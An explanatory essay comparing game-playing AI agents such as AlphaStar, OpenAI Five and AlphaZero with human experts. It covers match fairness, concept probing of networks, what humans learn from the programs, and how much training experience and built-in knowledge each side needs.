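In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, winning 5–0 against each. DeepMind said the matches were played under professional match conditions, but they covered only a small part of the game, using a single map and only one of the three races, Protoss. TLO normally played another race, Zerg, though he was also a strong Protoss player. In January 2019, MaNa beat a different version of AlphaStar in a live exhibition game.

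An evenly matched player would win five games in a row about 3% of the time, so each 5–0 result is fairly good evidence that AlphaStar was stronger under those conditions. The Elo formula can't be used to estimate how much stronger, because with zero losses it gives an infinite lead. The professionals also faced a different agent in each game, so they had little chance to learn an opponent's habits and exploit them in the next one.

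DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. Critics replied that the averages hid short bursts of very fast and precise control in battle. Five days after publishing its account, DeepMind added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's, and that TLO's high count came partly from rapid-fire keys.

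The critics also objected to what AlphaStar could see. A human player moves a camera and sees one part of the map at a time. AlphaStar received a list of all the units visible anywhere on the map, and gave orders by specifying units and coordinates, so it couldn't misclick. DeepMind trained another version that had to move a camera, and found it almost as strong on an internal rating. This is some evidence that the wider view mattered little, but the rating came from games against other agents. In January, MaNa beat a prototype that had the camera restriction.

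### Korzekwa's attempt at a fair comparison

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, used replays to examine the purpose of the players' actions. In AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute over five seconds, and AlphaStar peaked at 495. MaNa's peak came early, when he was switching repeatedly between his workers and his main building, which probably had little effect on the game. AlphaStar's peak came in the battle that probably decided the game, when it moved units individually, concentrated fire on weak enemies and used special abilities at the right moments.

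He then compared the fastest five-second periods in 15 replays of professional matches with those in AlphaStar's games against MaNa. Outside combat, professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute, partly by repeating or holding down keys. In combat, their peaks were usually between 200 and 350, and he couldn't confidently identify any above 400 to 450 that consisted only of fighting. AlphaStar exceeded 400 in combat 14 times. Its combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa, while one professional won a match with a peak of 215.

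Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to substantially affect the result, and probably decided it. He isn't an expert player and had to judge by eye which actions belonged to combat, but the speed gap is too large for a few misclassified actions to remove. His evidence makes DeepMind's explanation difficult to accept for these matches, though it doesn't show that AlphaStar's strategy was poor.

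Some experienced players objected that speed is part of StarCraft skill. They argued that a professional's fingers can already move fast enough, and that players in battle are limited by how quickly they can decide what to do. Korzekwa's figures partly support this, since professionals press keys very quickly outside combat. But holding down one key is much easier than aiming a mouse at a series of moving units. AlphaStar's lead in combat could come from faster decisions, from not needing a mouse, or from both, and we can't tell which from a count of actions.

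### The restricted AlphaStar

DeepMind's next test, in 2019, removed much of the disputed advantage. AlphaStar played all three races on the public European servers, with a limited camera view. Packt Hub reports a limit of 22 non-duplicated actions every five seconds, or 264 a minute. This rate is within the range Korzekwa found for professionals in combat. Players could volunteer to be matched against the agent but were not told when they were facing it.

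The final version of AlphaStar placed in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players, or roughly the best 135, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. It won 61 of 90 games against high-ranked opponents, which implies a lead of about 129 Elo points over that group. It couldn't beat the world's best player. The computer scientist Dave Churchill told Scientific American that AlphaStar was not close to world-champion level and was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen.

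The trial wasn't completely blind. Some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games, and saw moves in the replays that looked extremely difficult for a human. DeepMind then began switching accounts. Korzekwa, writing before the final results appeared, found odd mistakes in replays that players attributed to AlphaStar. It sometimes trapped itself in its own base with new buildings, or continued with a plan that was clearly failing. He doubted that this version would be favoured in a rematch with TLO.

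On the public servers, AlphaStar played under limits much closer to a human player's. It was better than nearly everyone there but weaker than the best professionals. These results support a narrower but more reliable claim than the ten wins do.

### OpenAI Five against champions and the public

OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OG, by two games to none in April 2019. An evenly matched team would win both games a quarter of the time, so the score alone is weak evidence that OpenAI Five was the better team. The match also used a reduced version of Dota 2, with only the 17 heroes the agent had trained on and without several items that let a player control more than one unit at a time.

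OpenAI Five had some advantages over human players in how it interacted with the game. At every step it received about 16,000 values describing everything its team could see, while humans have to click on different parts of the map to get the same information. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average. Berner and colleagues give about 250 milliseconds as typical for a person, but found no reliable figures for Dota 2 professionals.

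The agent also had disadvantages. It didn't receive a few details available to human players, and Berner and colleagues think it could have become stronger without the hand-written scripts that made some of its decisions. They don't believe the differences in what the agent and human players could see significantly biased the comparison, but a match without those differences would be better evidence.

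After the match with OG, OpenAI let the public play against the agent for four days, partly to find out whether unusual tactics could beat it consistently. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games. In 3,140 of its wins, the human side abandoned the game, sometimes before play began. Excluding those wins, the agent won 4,075 games and lost 42, which is still 99%.

Those 42 losses were to 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once. The totals don't show whether such a team was very strong or had found a weakness it could use again. The 99% figure is the relevant one for someone choosing an opponent for the average player, but someone worried about deliberate attempts to beat the agent would need to know how the 29 teams won.

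### Performance and competence

The psychologist Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) offers a distinction that can help with these disputes. Competence is the underlying knowledge or ability that a person or machine has, and performance is what they do with it in a particular situation. The distinction comes from linguistics. For example, a fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Firestone, who writes mainly about machine vision, argues that a difference in performance is poor evidence of a difference in competence when the two sides face different constraints. He suggests giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the test to suit each.

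DeepMind took the first approach when it restricted AlphaStar's speed and view. Researchers could also slow StarCraft down until a professional had time to control every unit as carefully as AlphaStar did. If MaNa won most of those games, his earlier defeats would seem to be due more to the interface than to weaker strategy.

A defeat can mislead in the same way. Korzekwa considered three possible explanations for AlphaStar's January loss to MaNa: the agent struggled with the camera, it had too little training, or MaNa found a weakness that earlier versions shared. Korzekwa favoured the first two. The version that lost had trained only about as long as the agents that played TLO, which had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa.

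A handicap may not explain every loss, though. If the camera and short training were the main causes of AlphaStar's mistakes, the mistakes should have become rarer as the agent got used to the camera. But after further training, AlphaStar still made errors on the public servers similar to the one MaNa had exploited. That makes a real gap in its competence more likely, although Korzekwa thought the new restrictions or too little training could still be responsible.

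### Do only the results matter?

One objection is that fairness doesn't matter, because AlphaStar won its ten games and basketball players don't lose points for being tall. For some purposes this is right. A chess player who wants the best move doesn't care that the computer examines far more positions than a person can. Speed is also an advantage to an organisation choosing between a program and a person for a job, provided the program will have the same speed and information in the job as it had in the test.

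The objection fails when someone uses a result to predict performance under other conditions. OpenAI Five's win over OG provides little evidence about how it would play with the other 100 heroes. If AlphaStar won mainly by controlling its units quickly, its wins are also weak evidence that it would plan well in a game where speed doesn't help.

Fairness also matters to researchers who want to know what an agent has learned. AlphaStar's ten wins are consistent with both explanations Korzekwa offers: either it could plan far ahead and balance competing priorities, or StarCraft requires less of those abilities than people had thought.

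## Whether agents and experts know the same things about a game

Two chess players with the same rating can know different things. One may calculate well but misjudge quiet positions, while the other does the reverse. Similarly, an agent that matches or beats a grandmaster may not know the same things about chess. A researcher can ask the grandmaster to explain a move, though the explanation may be incomplete. AlphaZero outputs only move probabilities and a value estimate, so researchers have to examine its network to find out whether it represents concepts such as king safety.

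### Reading a network's activations

When a neural network processes a position, each of its layers turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called *activations*. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 main layers, and each produces 16,384 activations, or 256 for every square of the board. None of them comes with a label. *Concept probing* tests whether they contain information about a particular human idea. Researchers collect many positions, calculate how strongly the idea applies to each, and fit a simple formula that predicts this value from the activations of one layer:

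prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the activations, and the w's and b are numbers fitted to make the predictions as accurate as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a player can capture the opposing queen, the formula converts the sum into a probability. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the formula, called a *probe*, on new positions.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues' *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes probes fitted and tested on positions from human games, typically 100,000 for fitting and 30,000 for testing. Some of the concepts came from the chess engine Stockfish 8, whose programmers wrote formulas for concepts such as king safety and mobility. The researchers wrote another 116, including forks, pins and features of pawn structure. For numerical concepts, they scored each probe by r², which is 1 for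 perfect predictions and 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 4 and the probe gives 1, r² is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

The probe has to be simple because a board position already contains everything needed to work out whether the king is in danger. A powerful enough probe could compute the answer itself, even if AlphaZero did not represent that danger. McGrath and colleagues used a weighted sum, which can compute very little by itself, and penalised probes for using many activations. As a check, they also fitted probes directly to the board input. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations, which suggests that the network had computed something relevant to them.

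A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses that information to choose a move. The probe may also be detecting something that tends to accompany the concept. For example, a probe for king safety could do fairly well by detecting whether a player has castled.

### The order in which AlphaZero learned chess

McGrath and colleagues applied their probes to versions of AlphaZero saved at different points in a training run of one million steps. Early on, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. Their accuracy began to rise after about 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps r² was above 0.75 in the middle of the network. Many other concepts became easier to predict from about 32,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar results.

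The researchers also reversed the procedure and used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's value estimate. Material, the balance of pieces between the two sides, became predictive first, at about 16,000 training steps, and human beginners also learn it first. King safety, threats and mobility became predictive from about 32,000 steps. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero's estimates implied relative piece values close to those that beginners learn from books.

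Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, described the same progression after examining samples of 100 games between versions from different stages of training, before he saw the other results. The version from 16,000 steps often misjudged exchanges of pieces. At 32,000 steps AlphaZero valued material well but underestimated attacks on its king, and by 128,000 it was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. Because his description matches the probe results, it is less likely that the probes had picked up only accidental correlations.

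The match with human concepts was incomplete. Probes did poorly on several ideas about pawns, such as how many stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The method could be at fault, since its penalty for using many activations may make the probes worse at detecting concepts that depend on many pieces.

In other cases, the errors reflect a real difference between the programs. The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation included 12 positions that the probe rated as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave this out because its search follows exchanges to the end, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for the capture in its own evaluation.

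### Two routes to the same openings

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while those of human players became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves in bits. AlphaZero starts at 4.32 bits, an even choice among all 20 legal moves. After a million steps, three training runs had narrowed this to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven or eight moves. Recorded human games from 1400 to 1800 have 0.33 bits, because nearly all of them begin by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top players was 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four moves. The final figures aren't directly comparable, because AlphaZero's training procedure is designed to add variety to its games.

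AlphaZero's preferred moves could also differ between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies on the third move: the Berlin Defence, which develops a knight, and a6, which moves a pawn one square. Two of four AlphaZero runs gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave a6 between 86% and 89%. Human players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it in top-level play. Players now see little difference between the two moves. Identical programs with different random starting weights can settle on different replies, so a difference in preferred moves is weak evidence that an agent and a person understand chess differently.

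### Looking ahead inside the network

McGrath and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead before the tree search begins. They could predict from the network's activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and the predictions improved from layer to layer. When they searched the activations for patterns without specifying a concept in advance, they found one in the third layer that resembled a count of how many opposing pieces could move to each square.

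Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, provides stronger evidence. Its recent networks reportedly play at grandmaster strength without a tree search, evaluating only one position per move. In a 2024 paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. The network's choice of move depended unusually strongly on the activations for the square where its own following move would land. Unlike a probe, this test changes the information and measures the effect on the decision, so it shows that the network uses information it has computed about later moves. The researchers used selected tactical positions, so the network may not look ahead this way in every position.

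Psychologists have tried to separate what human players recognise at a glance from what they work out by searching. These results show that the two can't be cleanly separated in an agent either, because some of what looks like recognition is a short search that the network has learned to do internally.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The probes test only for ideas that people already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas that people lack and then teach them to people. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular combination of activations that rises or falls together. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with an inferior line from the same position. They then used convex optimisation to find a simple direction along which the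 activations scored higher in the selected line.

This method produces many candidate concepts, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped that version choose the same moves as the full program in other positions. They also discarded a concept if activations from human games could account for it as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games did. They separately increased a concept's strength inside the network and checked whether the network's choice of moves changed accordingly.

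Four grandmasters then each solved a set of puzzles, studied positions along with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four scored higher on the new puzzles, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points, an average of about 22.

Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles. If these were split equally among the three stages, each test contained 12 to 16 puzzles, and the players each gained between one and five correct answers. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. Schut and colleagues describe no control group of grandmasters who practised without the concepts, so familiarity with this kind of puzzle could explain part of the improvement. They also report a case in which a player failed to learn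 a concept.

The study is therefore good evidence that very strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's examples, but it doesn't establish how much. It didn't measure whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go provides a much larger but uncontrolled test. Since AlphaGo's victory in 2016, professionals have made neural-network programs part of their daily training. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023) that professionals made better decisions after such programs appeared. The players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

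Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge professionals' moves. This is sensible because no person can judge them as accurately, but a player who imitates the program will appear to have improved whether or not they know why the move is good. A move that is new to the historical record can also be one that every professional is now copying. Other researchers have found that professionals' play has converged on fewer patterns since the programs arrived.

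Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, examine whole positions instead of single moves. They treat a Go board as a network of groups of stones and areas that neither side yet controls. To measure the connections, they try adding a stone at each of several random points and record how it changes a strong program's forecast of who will own each part of the board. Two groups are closely connected if their forecasts change together. They enter the connections in a matrix and call its largest eigenvalue *strategic tension*. It is high when many parts of the board depend strongly on one another, so that a move in one fight can affect several others.

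In professional games, tension over the first 200 moves stayed roughly level from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level and closer to that of the programs. General improvement is unlikely to explain the rise, because stronger players have lower tension. Beginners have the highest, because they crowd their stones into frequent local fights that keep surrounding areas unsettled.

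The rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, which is a problem for the claim in the paper's title. Cerioli and colleagues point to the early Go programs of that period, but those programs were much weaker than professionals, who probably could have learned little from them. Other changes in professional Go could have started the trend and AlphaGo could then have accelerated it, but the data can't separate these causes.

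Professionals also handle the complexity less well than the programs. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost at least three points by their program's estimate. In games that were still close, professionals made such errors on 4.4% of moves, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of tournament programs. The professionals' rate approached 15% late in the game. They seem to have adopted a more complicated style without playing it as accurately as the programs, though using a neural-network program to identify errors may favour programs of the same kind.

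### Does shared knowledge make the skills comparable?

Together, these findings support an argument that the skill of an agent and that of an expert are comparable in content as well as in results:

1. The agent's network contains information that matches concepts experts use.
2. The agent uses this information to choose its moves.
3. Experts can learn further concepts from the agent.
4. Those concepts help them in positions they haven't studied.
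5. Therefore the agent and the expert have at least some knowledge of the same kind, and researchers can compare what each knows concept by concept.

Probes provide strong evidence that AlphaZero contains information about dozens of concepts that nobody built in, and they found these concepts in more than one training run. It is less certain that AlphaZero uses them, because a probe can find information that plays no part in the decision. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this and explain why it is difficult to test by changing one concept in a position at a time. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from check, moving the queen to where the opponent can't capture it also puts the king in check, so more than one concept changes. Experiments that alter the network's activations directly, like those on Leela and the strengthening of concepts in AlphaZero, avoid this problem, but they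 can push the network into states that no real position would produce. They have also covered far fewer concepts than the probes.

People might also copy an agent's moves without learning the reasons for them. In the grandmaster study, the final puzzles were new, so remembering AlphaZero's earlier moves wouldn't have been enough to solve them. But the players saw only positions and lines of play, so they had to come up with their own explanations. Those explanations might lead to AlphaZero's moves in a dozen puzzles but to different moves in other positions. Testing this would require positions where the player's stated reason and the direction in the network lead to different moves.

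In Go, copying is harder to rule out. Professionals can memorise a program's openings, and some of the added tension later in the game may result from those openings. Cerioli and colleagues themselves warn that learners can passively copy a program's output instead of doing their own reasoning.

Another objection is that some of an agent's knowledge may match no human concept. When McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns without naming concepts in advance, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found something similar in another network of grandmaster strength. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute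 most to its playing strength.

A network may use a concept in its earlier layers and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe can't read, so poor detection doesn't prove that the deeper layers contain alien ideas. The success in teaching AlphaZero's concepts doesn't answer the objection either. Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that another network could learn from examples, so their results don't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge a person could learn.

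Experts also know things that agents don't. Attackers have beaten very strong Go programs by exploiting gaps in the programs' knowledge of things that even amateurs know. A list of the concepts that a program shares with people would not have revealed those gaps.

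## How much experience each needs, and what each brings to it

A human expert and an agent can play a game equally well after very different amounts of practice. A learner's *sample efficiency* is how little experience it needs to reach a given level of performance. Comparing two learners fairly requires counting their experience in the same unit and accounting for *prior knowledge*, which is what each learner knew before its first try, whether innate, learned earlier, given as instructions or built in by designers.

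### Years of self-play

The most often quoted training figures date from 2017 to 2019. OpenAI (2019) reported that OpenAI Five trained on about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman estimated that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours to become a professional, according to a news report, *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches*. The table compares his estimate with the developers' figures for their agents.

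| Learner | Experience | Time taken | Starting point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first version | 4.9 million games of Go | about 3 days | random weights, rules | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger version | 29 million games of Go | about 40 days | random weights, rules | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero | 44 million games of chess | 9 hours | random weights, rules | Silver and colleagues |
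| AlphaZero | 24 million games of shogi | 12 hours | random weights, rules | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero | 21 million games of Go | 34 hours | random weights, rules | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | up to 200 years of StarCraft II per agent | 14 days | human replays | DeepMind |
| OpenAI Five | about 45,000 years of Dota 2 | 10 months | random weights, hand-written reward and scripts | OpenAI |
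| Dota 2 professional | 12,000 to 20,000 hours | 4 to 7 years at 8 hours a day | childhood, other games, advice | Brockman's estimate |

OpenAI Five played for 45,000 years, or about 394 million hours. A person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours to turn professional, so OpenAI Five played for roughly 20,000 to 33,000 times as long.

That ratio depends on whether each hero's play is counted separately. A professional controls one hero, while OpenAI Five's network controlled all five on a team and learned from each of them. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reported that the bots' 180 years of play a day became 900 if each bot was counted separately. Counting the full 45,000 years this way raises the ratio to between 100,000 and 160,000.

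The ratio is lower if the question is how much play the method needed. Berner and colleagues trained their second, stronger agent with about 20% of the computation used for OpenAI Five. If its experience shrank in proportion, the ratio would be between about 4,000 and 6,600. But the second agent started with a design that the engineers had spent ten months working out, so it benefited indirectly from the first agent's games.

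OpenAI's agent also learned little from each game. Berner and colleagues tried reusing training data in small-scale experiments. Learning took about twice as long when they used each piece of data two or three times, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from learning to play competently. They therefore used each piece about once and generated more, which made sense because simulated games were easy to generate. OpenAI described reducing the amount of experience needed as a next challenge for reinforcement learning.

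The gap in Go is smaller. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, and the first AlphaGo Zero played about 45 times as many. After 36 hours, halfway through its training, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which suggests a ratio nearer 22 for reaching that level. Agents had also become more efficient. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* gives 30 million training games for the earlier AlphaGo, six times as many as AlphaGo Zero, even though the earlier program had started from human games.

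These counts leave out the positions that AlphaGo Zero examined without playing them, in the 1,600 simulations it ran before each training move.

AlphaGo Zero was also late to learn some things that people find easy. A *ladder* in Go is a repeating sequence of captures that can run across the whole board, and beginners learn it in their first lessons. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders much later in training than many subtler ideas. A teacher can explain the pattern in a minute, and the pupil can then follow it anywhere on the board, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network had to learn it from the results of games.

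### Atari games in two hours

More recent agents need far less play, at least in simple video games. The Atari 100k benchmark allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, at 60 frames a second, so the limit is about 1 hour and 51 minutes of play per game. DQN, the DeepMind agent that made Atari a standard test in 2015, trained for about 38 days of play per game.

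Researchers report the results as human-normalised scores:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

If random play scores 100 points, a person 1,100 and the agent 600, the agent's normalised score is 0.5. The human scores come from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, so the agent and the tester had similar amounts of experience with each game itself.

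*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Weirui Ye and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the tester on average under this limit. Its mean score was about 1.9 and its median slightly above 1. EfficientZero builds on MuZero. Among other changes, it trains the network so that the hidden state the network predicts after an action matches the one it computes from the next real screen. This gives the network detailed feedback on every frame, even when the score doesn't change.

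Max Schwarzer and colleagues' *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) showed that an agent could get close to this without tree search. Their agent, BBF, uses a larger network than earlier agents of its kind, trains on each stored experience many times, and periodically resets some of its weights so that early experience doesn't limit later learning. BBF averaged 1.05 over the middle half of its results. EfficientZero V2 (2024) reached a mean of about 2.4 and a median of about 1.3.

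So deep reinforcement learning no longer always needs vastly more play than a person. But these results come from a favourable set of games. Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in 2019, chose games that existing agents could already learn, and researchers have since refined their methods on the same 26 games for years. A few very high scores can also raise the mean a lot, which obscures weak results in other games. BBF's median was about 0.92, so it scored below the tester in at least half the games.

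*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares people and agents when neither had much help. It presents a system that uses a language model to write small browser games and then trains agents on them. Twenty people recruited online played eight of the games for 100 seconds each, with instructions only about the controls. The researchers measured how much play agents trained with two standard methods, PPO and IMPALA, needed to match the average human score.

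At least one of the two methods, PPO and IMPALA, reached the human average in six of the eight games. PPO reached it after a million steps in a version of Flappy Bird, and IMPALA after 81 million in the platform game coinrun. Neither reached it in the cave-flying game caveflyer or in VVVVVV, where the player flips gravity to get past obstacles. If the games ran at 60 frames a second for the human players, their 100 seconds of play equals 6,000 steps, so the agents needed about 170 times as much play in Flappy Bird and 13,500 times as much in coinrun.

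Truong and colleagues present the study as an illustration of their software. They didn't adjust the methods to each game or test agents designed for sample efficiency, such as BBF. The gap would probably be smaller with such an agent, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. At the average speed the researchers report for IMPALA with this type of network, 81 million steps take only about four minutes on a machine with four high-end graphics processors.

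### What people bring to a new game

A person who has never seen the video game VVVVVV still has some idea of what to do. Spikes look dangerous, a platform looks solid, and whatever moves when you press a key is probably the character you control. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much such expectations help by preventing players from using them.

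Forty people played an unfamiliar platform game without instructions and finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. Another forty played the same game with new textures that disguised the ladders and enemies. They needed about two minutes and 6,500 actions. A reinforcement-learning agent that received extra reward for reaching situations it couldn't predict needed about four million actions for each version, more than 1,300 times as many as people needed in the first version and about 600 times as many as in the second. The new textures hardly affected the agent, because it had no prior expectations about what ladders look like.

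Dubey and colleagues then altered a second game one cue at a time. People took about two minutes to complete the original. Their time more than doubled when plain coloured blocks replaced the recognisable objects, and more than tripled when misleading appearances made harmful things look attractive. Hiding which parts of the screen were objects, or making things of the same kind look different, slowed people down even more. With several cues hidden together, they needed over 20 minutes. So the most useful knowledge was the quite general knowledge that the world consists of objects and that things that look alike behave alike.

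So a raw comparison of playing times partly measures how well a game suits human expectations. Yet the players finished even the hardest version, where very little of what they knew about ladders or monsters applied. They could still make a guess about a coloured patch, test the guess and remember the result.

Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built EMPA, an agent that works this way, and described it in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). EMPA starts with a vocabulary for describing games, with concepts for different types of objects, objects that move by themselves or chase others, what happens when two objects collide, and goals such as collecting everything of one kind. A set of rules written in this vocabulary is a small program, so EMPA can run it to predict what will happen.

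EMPA infers the rules of a new game as it plays. It compares many possible sets of rules, using Bayesian inference to raise the probability of sets that predict what happened and lower the probability of those that don't. It explores by bringing together objects whose interaction is still uncertain, and plans by simulating the game under the rules that are currently most probable.

On 90 Atari-style games, EMPA learned about as fast as people, often within minutes of play. Tsividis and colleagues also tested two deep reinforcement-learning agents, Double DQN and Rainbow, which needed far more experience and failed to reach human performance in many of the games. This is strong evidence that knowledge about objects and goals is enough for an agent to learn games of this type as fast as people do.

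It is weaker evidence that people learn in the same way, because EMPA had help that people don't get. Its designers wrote the games in the same description language that EMPA uses for its theories, so the correct rules were always among those it could consider. It also received a list of objects and their positions, which people have to pick out from the screen.

### Learning from someone else's lives

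People can also avoid some experience by asking someone who has already had it. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach behind EMPA to include advice. Its ten games looked like grids of coloured squares, so players had to discover what each colour did. The 120 participants each played five games and had 15 lives to complete four levels. A third had no advice, a third could read a message from an earlier human player, and the rest could read one from the computer model.

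Without advice, the median participant completed nine of the ten games within ten lives, and the model completed all ten. A Double DQN agent completed no levels. It would have needed much more play to learn anything useful, so its failure mainly confirms that such agents learn slowly at first. The language model Llama 3.1 70B never completed more than one level of a game, even with prompts that helped it plan. It predates most reasoning models, so its results are little evidence of how they handle unfamiliar games.

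One written message reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. In four of the games, players and models that received warnings about dangers died 37% to 67% less often. Advice helped least in games that depended on quick reactions, where players still had to practise the movements.

The model treats advice as another kind of evidence:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

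T is a theory of the game's rules, E is the agent's experience and L is the message. P(T) is the theory's probability before any evidence, and is higher for simpler rules. To estimate P(E | T), the model replays its own actions 20 times in a simulation of the theory and counts how often the observed events occur. To estimate P(L | T), it uses a language model to calculate the probability that a player who believed the theory would write that message.

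Suppose the model initially assigns equal probability to yellow squares being deadly and being harmless. It then receives a warning to avoid yellow. A player who thought yellow was deadly would be ten times as likely to write this warning as one who thought it was harmless. The odds become 10 to 1, so the probability that yellow is deadly rises from 50% to about 91%. If the model later touches a yellow square and survives, the theory that yellow is deadly loses most of its probability, because survival was unlikely under that theory.

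Bad advice can prevent that correction. About 11% of the human messages contained errors, including one that warned against harmless green squares. The participant and the model that received this warning avoided green squares completely for their first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times on average. Neither recipient had a chance to find out that the warning was wrong.

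Advice can also build up. Colas and colleagues ran chains of ten models, each with only two lives before it had to write a message for the next. Performance improved along the chain in every game that the first model hadn't already mastered, although it sometimes fell in two of them. Each model needs little experience of its own because it starts with what earlier models found out.

AlphaZero cannot use messages like these. Some reinforcement-learning agents can follow language, but Colas and colleagues note that these agents first need thousands of episodes in which someone has paired messages with play. The researchers left such agents out of the comparison because the agents would have learned nothing from a single new message.

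### Counting what was built in

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill by itself is a poor measure of intelligence. A developer can produce high skill at one task by writing the solution into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met. A simplified version for one task is:

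efficiency = skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

By this definition, a system that reaches the same skill with half the prior knowledge and half the experience is twice as intelligent. Chollet's full version expresses these quantities in terms of information, but nobody can calculate them for a person, so the formula is more useful as a list of what a comparison must report.

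For OpenAI Five, the experience term is enormous, whatever we assume about the other terms. On Atari, though, BBF scored about as well as the games tester after similar practice and with much less prior knowledge. On those games alone, that would count in BBF's favour. But Chollet's measure averages over a range of tasks, and BBF starts from scratch in each game, while the tester carries everything learned in one game into the next. PlayTrain's results also suggest that good performance on the standard 26 games doesn't automatically carry over to ordinary methods on new games.

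Designers' choices also count as prior knowledge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that people had built tree search, as well as the rules, into DeepMind's programs. He took the programs' success as evidence for giving learning systems more innate structure.

Silver and colleagues disclose most of this. Their list of AlphaZero's domain knowledge includes the rules, the grid-shaped network, an encoding of how each piece moves, and smaller items such as scaling the random noise in the search to the typical number of legal moves.

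Some of these choices replace experience. A Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero's designers used these symmetries to turn each training position into eight. Without that step, a program would have to learn the symmetries from its games. AlphaZero omitted the step because it also had to play chess, which lacks these symmetries, so even in Go it had slightly less built-in knowledge than AlphaGo Zero.

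Programmers wrote the value of a bishop pair and the dangers of an exposed king into older chess programs. AlphaZero's designers built in less, and what they built in was more general. A person also starts a first game of chess knowing the rules but, unlike AlphaZero, has no reliable way to examine hundreds of positions before each move.

### Evolution and childhood as training

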